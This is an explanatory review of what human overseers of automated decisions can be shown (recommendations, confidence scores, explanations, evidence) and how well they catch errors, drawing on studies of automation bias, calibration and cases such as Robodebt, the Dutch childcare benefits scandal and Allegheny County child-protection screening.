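# What Information Human Decision-Makers Should Receive When Overseeing Automated Decisions

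## What does an overseer do, and what can they be shown?

In human oversight of automated decisions, a person called the overseer monitors a computer system that makes or proposes decisions, and has the power to correct it. Welfare agencies use such systems to check claims, hospitals use them to read scans, and banks use them to grant or refuse credit. Some systems use machine learning, and others follow fixed rules written by a programmer. The system takes in data about a case and produces an output, such as that a claim looks fraudulent or that a scan shows a bleed. The overseer then accepts, changes or rejects the output. Researchers and regulators disagree about what the overseer should see before deciding.

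### The overseer's position

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation has to assign people to the job deliberately, and that their work should be judged by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the job usually falls to subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to staff trained to spot AI failures.

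*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares some overseers to a gate and others to a switch. An overseer at a gate must approve an action before it happens, while one at a switch can stop or redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself, as when an operator has a few seconds to veto an action. They need different information because the person at the gate stops to consider every case, while the person at the switch first has to notice which cases need attention. Other overseers review a sample of decisions already in force. This is often the only affordable way to check a high volume of cases, but the EDPS points out that the harm may have happened by then and that errors outside the sample may never be found.

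Suppose a benefits office requires an official to decide whether to stop a payment when a system flags a claim. The system compares claims with other data and flags one as improper, with a score of 80%, because an employer reported paying the claimant wages in weeks for which the claimant declared none. Two officials each review the claim. One sees only the flag and the score, while the other sees the employer's payroll record.

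The office is invented, but its set-up is common. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax office income data with what welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many approved them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

### What oversight is for

The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, including slowing the machine down, preserving somebody's job and proving to the public that something has been done. Three purposes bear most directly on what the overseer should see: catching errors, respecting the affected person and having someone answerable for the result.

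An overseer's most obvious job is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and then began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to reply, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of these determinations to be wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong, so many errors got past review. The gap between the two rates does not measure how much the reviewers helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

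Some errors arise because the system lacks a fact about the case. A medical tool may estimate the risk of an operation by assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, and only someone who knows about the refusal can correct it. A bias against one group of people is a pattern across many cases, so neither of the two benefits officials could find it by examining a single claim more closely. Gaube and colleagues assign that kind of monitoring to a separate layer of oversight, which works on aggregate data over days or weeks.

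The second purpose concerns the person affected by the decision. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong and a weaker form of the argument. In the strong form, a decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. If so, what the official sees hardly matters. In the weaker form, which they find more palatable, a human can protect the person's dignity by listening to their circumstances, giving reasons and letting them contest the outcome. The official's information then matters a good deal. A claimant who is told "The system was 80% sure" has nothing to answer, but one who is told "Your employer reported wages for March" can respond, perhaps by showing that the wages went to someone with the same name.

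Answerability, the remaining purpose, also depends on information. Crootof and colleagues write that an overseer with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately bear responsibility for it, while one who lacks them may merely take blame that belongs elsewhere.

These purposes can require different information. A benefits office that cares only about its error rate could show officials just a score, provided the score made them right more often, which an experiment can test. An office that also owes its claimants reasons has a use for the payroll record even if it doesn't make officials more accurate.

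### What the overseer can see

Information is one of several things an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, control over one's own actions, intentions that fit the role, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect. The overseer's screen can provide four kinds of information to support it.

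The least an overseer can be shown is a recommendation, which is the answer or action the system proposes, without reasons, such as "improper" or "stop the payment". A confidence score adds a number or label for the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes it as a statistical measure of the certainty or reliability of a prediction or decision, often in the form of a percentage. An explanation is an account of why the system gave its output, such as a list of the factors that weighed most or a written rationale. Evidence consists of the records, quotations, images or measurements that bear on the case and exist independently of the system's judgment, such as the payroll record in an employer's files.

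The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration and its discrimination. A score is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that about 80% of cases scored 80% turn out as stated. Discrimination is how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. A well-calibrated score can still have very little discrimination.

Writers often confuse confidence scores with risk scores. A risk score is the system's prediction of how likely an event is, such as a tumour being malignant or a child coming to harm, while a confidence score measures how far to trust a prediction. The confusion is understandable, because both come as percentages and one number can serve as both in a yes-or-no task. If a system puts the chance that a claim is improper at 80%, and therefore outputs "improper", the 80% is also its confidence in the flag. The 80% in the benefits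 office is attached to the flag and serves as a confidence score there. The two scores differ when the risk is low. A tool that puts a patient's risk of cancer at 5% and labels the tumour benign reports a low risk and high confidence in the label.

Whether the 5% is a sound estimate is a separate question. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) observes that a model may give its most reliable risk estimates for the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so an estimate near 50% can be a good one.

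A risk estimate that looks precise can also be unreliable. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied the type of model, how the inputs were defined and measured, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients, then applied every model to the same 100 women. The models separated malignant from benign tumours well across the whole group, but their estimates for individual women varied widely. Even with training sets of 10,000 simulated patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 10% risk as the threshold for action, about 11% of the models, on average, would have led to a different decision from the majority. A doctor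 normally sees the estimate from only one such model and is not shown what the others would have given.

People also often confuse an explanation of the system's output with evidence about the case. Suppose the benefits system lists "recent change of address" and "irregular past claims" as the factors behind its flag. The list may accurately describe how the system reached its output and still not help the official tell whether this claim is improper.

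*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the point with two passages in which a system has highlighted the words behind its answer. The first is a film review that the system classes as positive. It highlights the praise in the opening lines, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, so the highlights explain the mistake without revealing it. The second is a passage from a trusted source, used to answer where Albert Einstein was born. The highlighted words state that he was born in Ulm. Both passages are displayed the same way, but the highlighted words establish the answer only in the second.

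In practice, explanations and evidence often arrive mixed. "Flagged because an employer reported wages in March" is an explanation that names a piece of evidence, and its usefulness to an official depends on whether they can open the record. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), which covers software that checks whether websites are accessible to disabled users, suggests that a report to a human auditor should separate what the software observed, the rule that applies and the model's interpretation, and should keep any evidence that points the other way. On a benefits claim, the observation would be the payroll entry, the rule would be the duty to declare earnings, and the interpretation would be that the claimant broke that duty. An official might accept the entry and the rule but reject the interpretation because the claimant had reported the wages late or on a different form.

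### When a fact is verifiable, and for whom

Evidence helps an overseer who can use it. A verifiable fact is evidence whose truth and relevance the overseer can check with the time, access and skill they have. Fok and Weld treat a task's verifiability as a matter of degree, which depends on how much time and effort it takes to check and what the person already knows about the task.

The payroll record shows how demanding the definition is. To check its truth, the official has to confirm that the entry belongs to this claimant and that the employer filed it. To check its relevance, the official has to know which weeks the claim covers and which earnings the rules count. A trained official with access to the employer's filings might do this in minutes. For a temporary worker who sees only a summary line and has a queue to clear, the same record is little more than another assertion. Similarly,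 a CT scan is checkable for a radiologist but for almost no one else.

No one can check some outputs this way. A prediction about whether a person released from custody will reoffend concerns something that has not happened yet, and Fok and Weld note that no explanation can remove the element of chance from it. An overseer can verify the record of past offences, which is evidence for the prediction but cannot confirm it.

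### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for information. An official who reads "80%" and never asks for the file shows automation bias even if the flag is correct.

The first pair of terms has a weakness because it judges reliance by outcomes. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that draw the same advice from the system. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By that standard, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it properly once and improperly once, although no one could have told the cases apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person deferred to the system when it was more likely than the person to be right. Their objection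 is a good one where chance decides the outcome, but it is weaker for a payroll question, where the answer already exists and somebody could have looked it up.

Complementarity means that a person and a system together decide better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard, because a poor judge who copies a good system will decide better than before but no better than the system alone.

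### The question in dispute

One view is that the overseer should get the facts. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer, and that most explanations do not. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system need not recommend anything. It supplies evidence for and against whichever hypotheses the person wants to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend". With evaluative AI, the benefits official might compare the hypothesis that the claimant hid wages with the hypothesis that the employer filed them under the wrong name. The method is new enough that Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, are still proposing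 a formal basis for it.

Others, including the EDPS, would show scores. The EDPS recommends that systems display confidence scores to help operators judge reliability, along with a clear rationale for each decision. Scores are practical because they are available for every case, take a second to read, and do not expose anyone's payroll history to an official who may not need it. (The EDPS checklist also recommends that interfaces mask sensitive data that a review does not strictly require.) It is less clear whether scores improve decisions, and Sterz and colleagues describe the reported benefits as inconsistent.

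A third camp would use the score before the overseer sees anything, to choose which cases go to a person and which the system decides. This is called routing. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on appointing competent reviewers. Its experiment tested the selection of cases but did not observe what reviewers did with them.

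Some doubt that any display can fix human oversight. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and, according to Sterz and colleagues, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any law relies on them to do so. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up Green's charge that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the damage. One case that supports these doubts is the Polish employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to override the result, but the EDPS reports that the screen made it hard for them to judge whether a classification was accurate. A better screen would have fixed that problem, but the EDPS also reports that advisers had too many clients, too little training and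 no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

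## How well do people catch the errors of automated systems?

Green argues against oversight policies on the grounds that officials mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Research on people working with automated systems largely supports this claim, though child-protection workers in one US county corrected many of their system's errors.

### What the policies assume

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorts the 41 policy documents by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Fourteen stress that officials keep discretion to depart from the system's output. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest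 that officials must be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

According to Green, an agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, sometimes by deferring to the system and sometimes by overriding it. London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

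Understanding the system does not seem to help much either. In the studies Green cites, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes led them to trust incorrect predictions more. Showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

If people tend to override at the wrong moments, a higher override rate doesn't show that review is better. That is a problem for regulators who want to see regular overrides, including those whose guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. Green proposes that agencies repair or abandon an algorithm they don't trust to run without frequent overrides. Agencies would also have to publish their evidence that oversight works, and win public approval, before using a system.

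The evidence about judges is less clear than the evidence about police. A face match is right or wrong, but a judge who overrides a release recommendation has not necessarily made a mistake, because the tool leaves out things a judge has to consider. The difference in how judges treated Black and white defendants with equal scores is harder to justify this way.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like an overseer who must approve a decision before it takes effect.

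On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores. However, they fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The AI usually helped the person, but the combination rarely did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better at the task. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI. When people were better alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people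 alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers add most when they know more than the system, and least when an agency adopted the system because its staff were making mistakes.

Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation, made no significant difference on average. This is evidence against a large general benefit from either, but either could still help in particular settings. The analysis compared experiments with and without these displays, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Helpful and harmful displays could also have cancelled out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such features interact, and that explanations may matter more with some types of AI, for example, but they had too few studies to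 test this.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and read newer studies of generative systems, and the agents will keep adding to the collection. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, so more capable systems have not removed the gap.

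The update does differ on explanations, with larger gains over people working alone in experiments that included AI explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, since studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too. Even if explanations caused the gains, they may have led people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were more often, rather than helping them catch its errors.

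The right comparison for a benefits office depends on why an official is involved. If the law requires an official to decide, the office can reasonably ask whether the official does better with the system than without it, and the answer is usually yes. If the official is there as a safeguard, the office needs to know whether the official improves on the system alone, and the average result is discouraging. Neither comparison measures how many wrong outputs people caught.

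### When the advice is wrong

Several medical experiments come closer to counting these errors, because the researchers knew which pieces of advice were wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one method of DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells.

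In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgment must be higher than that, because the 560 include all the cases in which the advice was right. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image.

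The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. When they had no time limit, their estimates were off by 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without it. The average can improve even if harmful switches outnumber helpful ones, because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing 25%.

Along with the AI's recommendation, these experts saw the cells it had detected marked on the screen and typical examples to explain its reasoning. A pathologist could in principle check the marks one by one, but counting cells is slow, and half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, but the countdown raised their average error from 19.4 points to 27.8. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts also relied on it more when they felt sure of their assisted answers, so an overseer's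 confidence may be a poor guide to whether they have checked enough.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which mammography readers fared much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when it was wrong, but still fell from 82% to 46%.

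People seem especially vulnerable to an automated system's errors on difficult cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 experiment on liver cancer, pathologists working alone classified 76% of the hardest slides correctly. Their accuracy rose to 95% when the model gave them a correct prediction and fell to 31% when it gave them an incorrect one. On easier slides, incorrect predictions lowered their accuracy from 92% to 65%. The slides the model misclassified may also have been harder for people, which could explain part of the drop.

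The damage was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment. Participants interpreted images before and after receiving a heatmap and a yes-or-no answer from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). If the overall figures held at any error rate, the feedback would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 74% of cases. The same calculation for the hardest liver slides gives a limit of about 29%. People can therefore benefit from a system on average while catching few of its errors, provided the errors are rare enough.

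### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Experiments like these have a known right answer and no consequences for a patient, whereas officials in the Netherlands reviewed real claims that could affect a family's income. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to score how likely childcare benefit applications were to contain false or inaccurate information. A high score could send an application to a civil servant for manual review. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the system had scored it as high risk.

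The officials did have evidence, because they could ask parents for documents and check them, but they applied extremely strict rules. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the authorities could reclaim all the benefits paid and stop future ones because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave them an incentive to reclaim as much as possible. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

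It is hard to say how much of this harm came from the unexplained score. An official who doesn't know what prompted a flag has no specific suspicion to check, and has to search the whole file for a fault. Under such strict rules, that search could easily find one. Telling the official the reason might have narrowed the search, but the penalty for a missing signature would have been just as disproportionate.

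An explanation could have exposed one serious defect in the model. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the benefits office's use of applicants' nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials could not tell from the number on their screens that nationality was a factor. Seeing "nationality" in a list of reasons would at least have given them grounds to object, although they might not have done so, and a manager might not have listened.

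### Child-protection screening

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also worked with an unexplained risk score, but they corrected many of its errors. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, which estimates from public records how likely the child is to be taken into care or reported again. If the estimated risk of being taken into care was high enough, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

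A fault in the live system made it read some records as zero, so workers saw some scores that differed from what the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Most of the errors were small, but the larger ones made it possible to test how well workers catch errors, which no one could ethically have done by showing them wrong scores on purpose.

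Workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had noticed real problems.

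Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that were marked only because the score was wrongly inflated. They may have investigated so many of these because skipping an investigation required a supervisor's approval, or because they reasonably preferred an unnecessary visit to a missed case of abuse.

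De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the result largely to the other information available to workers. Workers heard the call and could open the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The score came without an explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether one would have helped. Workers might have spotted the fault in a list of the model's inputs, or they might have seen the list and decided they no longer needed to open the records.

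The study counted a score as correct if it matched what the model would have produced from accurate data, but that score could itself be wrong about the child. The results therefore show that workers could notice when the tool had misread a family's history, but not whether they could tell when an accurately calculated prediction was going to be wrong.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county that tested whether a similar score makes children safer. The trial followed 4,681 children reported to the county's child-protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The model used mainly the family's past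 contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

Children whose teams had access to the score did slightly better. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries were 21% lower, though the evidence for this was slightly weaker (p = 0.068). The trial found no detectable change in repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to detect most plausible effects on removals.

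The teams appear to have chosen better among families at every level of risk. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families or give more attention to those with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, the teams could concentrate on what had changed and on the current allegation. The screen also showed the probability behind each score, such as 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

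The score may also have corrected a human bias. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average predicted risk than other children with similar predicted risk, but the rates were comparable when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

These results support giving overseers a score, with two qualifications. Both counties used risk scores, so the results provide little evidence about confidence scores. Workers in both counties also had evidence independent of the score. The Colorado trial compared records alone with records plus a score, so no team had to decide from a score alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool would outperform the algorithm by itself, but they could not test this because leaving the decision to the algorithm was neither legal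 nor practical.

### Military targeting

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who described a system of the same name. They said it marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had very little time to decide whether a person should be bombed, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten, and that they did not have to examine the intelligence behind its choices.

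The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The rules don't show how long officers actually spent on each check. If the accounts are accurate, the check could reveal that a target was a woman, but not that the system had mistaken a man for a militant. An officer who knew the overall error rate of one in ten could not have used it to identify which targets were mistakes.

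More evidence might not have helped in Minab, an Iranian town where a strike killed about 120 children at a school in 2026. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began that February, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes reports in which US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

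If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who opened the file would have found support for the strike. The laws of war require attackers to verify their targets, but checking a recommendation against the same old records that produced it does little to verify it. The officer would have needed to know when the information was collected and have a newer source to compare it with. A benefits official faces the same problem, on a far smaller scale, when a payroll record shows a job that the claimant has since left.

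None of these organisations gave some overseers a score and others the underlying facts, and then compared their decisions. The Allegheny workers seem to have caught more errors than the Dutch officials, but they also had different training, different rules and less pressure to recover money. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a better display would have protected the Dutch parents, or whether the rules and targets would have made any display ineffective. Separating those causes requires experiments that change only what the overseer sees.

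## What does a confidence score tell an overseer?

A confidence score is worth showing only if it would help an overseer who understood it perfectly. It can help that overseer judge whether a flag is strong enough to act on, which a recommendation or a file of records alone doesn't settle. But the score reduces everything the system used to one number, so it leaves out information the overseer may need to notice a mistake.

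### Deciding when to act

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding. If the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of "no rain" is probably right, but the couple may still book a hall, because getting rained on would be much worse than booking a hall they don't use. They need the probability as well as the forecast to decide.

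The probability has to be calibrated. In symbols, P(outcome | score = s) = s, where s is any score the system gives.

Suppose a benefits official can either stop a payment or let it continue, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the claim is improper, C_FP the cost of stopping a rightful claim (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of paying an improper one (a false negative). Stopping the payment is a mistake only if the claim is rightful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of paying is p × C_FN. Stopping is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

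p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose stopping a rightful claim does 9 units of harm, because the family may miss its rent, and paying an improper one does 1. The official should then stop a payment only when the probability that the claim is improper is above 90%. For a claim scored at 80%, stopping has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and paying has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the official should pay even though the claim is probably improper.

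A list of facts doesn't provide this probability. An official who sees only the payroll record has to guess how often similar records are misleading, whereas a system may draw on thousands of past claims. The formula also separates a question of fact from a question of value, because the system supplies the probability and the agency has to state openly how much worse it considers one mistake than the other. This is the best argument for showing scores, although the formula leaves out the option of checking further before deciding.

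A miscalibrated score can lead to the wrong choice. If the system gave 95% to claims that were improper only 80% of the time, the official would stop them all. Developers can often correct the scores if they know how past cases turned out. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast rain, then replaced its raw scores with the frequencies observed at similar scores in past data. This reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean score and the actual frequency across bands of similar scores, from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy hardly changed. A benefits office would find this harder than a weather service, because it learns the truth mainly about the claims it investigates, which may not be typical.

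### Calibration without discrimination

If 5% of all claims are improper, a system could give every claim a 5% chance of being improper. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because they would not distinguish one claim from another. A useful score also needs discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

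A confidence score can be well calibrated but uninformative if it stays close to the average success rate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several confidence scores for small language models on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. One score came from asking the model how sure it was, and another from how often it repeated the same answer. After recalibration, the self-reported score had about half the calibration error of the repetition score, but it was also only about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. It mostly stayed close to the average success rate. An agency that compared the two only on calibration would choose the less informative score.

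A score can also rank cases usefully while greatly overstating the chance of success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the ranking is uncertain. A mathematician could reasonably use it to choose where to start, but the estimates are far too high to use in the threshold formula.

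Overseers can sometimes correct for a consistent bias in a confidence score. Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that people learned to do this when they got immediate feedback after every case, but few officials get such feedback. Correcting for bias also cannot make a score better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### What the score leaves out

The benefits system could have reached its 80% through Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence. If 5% of claims are improper, the odds that a claim is improper start at 1 to 19. The system then finds a payroll record of wages the claimant did not declare. Suppose such a record is 76 times as likely to turn up for an improper claim as for a proper one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 76, which makes them 76 to 19, or 4 to 1. This is a probability of 80%.

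Now suppose the official opens the record and finds that it belongs to someone else with the same name. The record no longer counts against the claimant, and the odds fall back to 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. The score may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in five claims scored at 80% is proper, and mix-ups over names may be one of the reasons. But an official who sees only the score can't tell that this claim is one of the exceptions.

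Another claim might score 80% because of twenty weak indications, such as late forms and changes of address. Finding an error in any one of them would not lower the score to 5%. The two claims have the same score but need different checks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Officials often have information of their own. Suppose the system's score is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the claimant has sent a letter that casts enough doubt on the payroll record to divide those odds by 4. If the system did not use the letter, the official should reduce the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it did, the 80% already takes the letter into account, and dividing the odds again would count the letter twice. With a threshold of 60%, that mistake would decide whether the payment stopped, and the official cannot tell from the score alone which calculation is right.

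Double counting can also make people too sure of a flag. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A patient flagged once has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Two flags based on independent evidence raise that to 83.1%. But if the doctor and the system had both reacted to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag would add almost nothing. A doctor who took the system's agreement as confirmation might then treat a patient who was very probably healthy.

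Amin and colleagues build a mathematical model of a person who always makes this double-counting mistake. The result depends on overlap, the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. When overlap is low, the system still improves the person's decisions. At intermediate levels, a weak system makes them worse than no system would, but a strong enough one can make up for the double counting. When overlap is high, either the person alone or the system alone does better than the two together. Real overseers also make other mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues ignored the overlap between their own information and the AI's prediction, but also gave the prediction too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance.

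A display could prevent some double counting by listing the records the system used. The official would then know whether to adjust for the letter, but would still have to judge the size of the adjustment, because in practice nobody has measured how much such a letter should change the odds.

### Where a language model's score comes from

Conventional classifiers, such as those that predict loan defaults, calculate a probability for each case as part of their normal operation. A language model produces text, so developers need some other way to score its answers.

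The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage. Its meaning varies from model to model, as Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found with a quiz on reading charts:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

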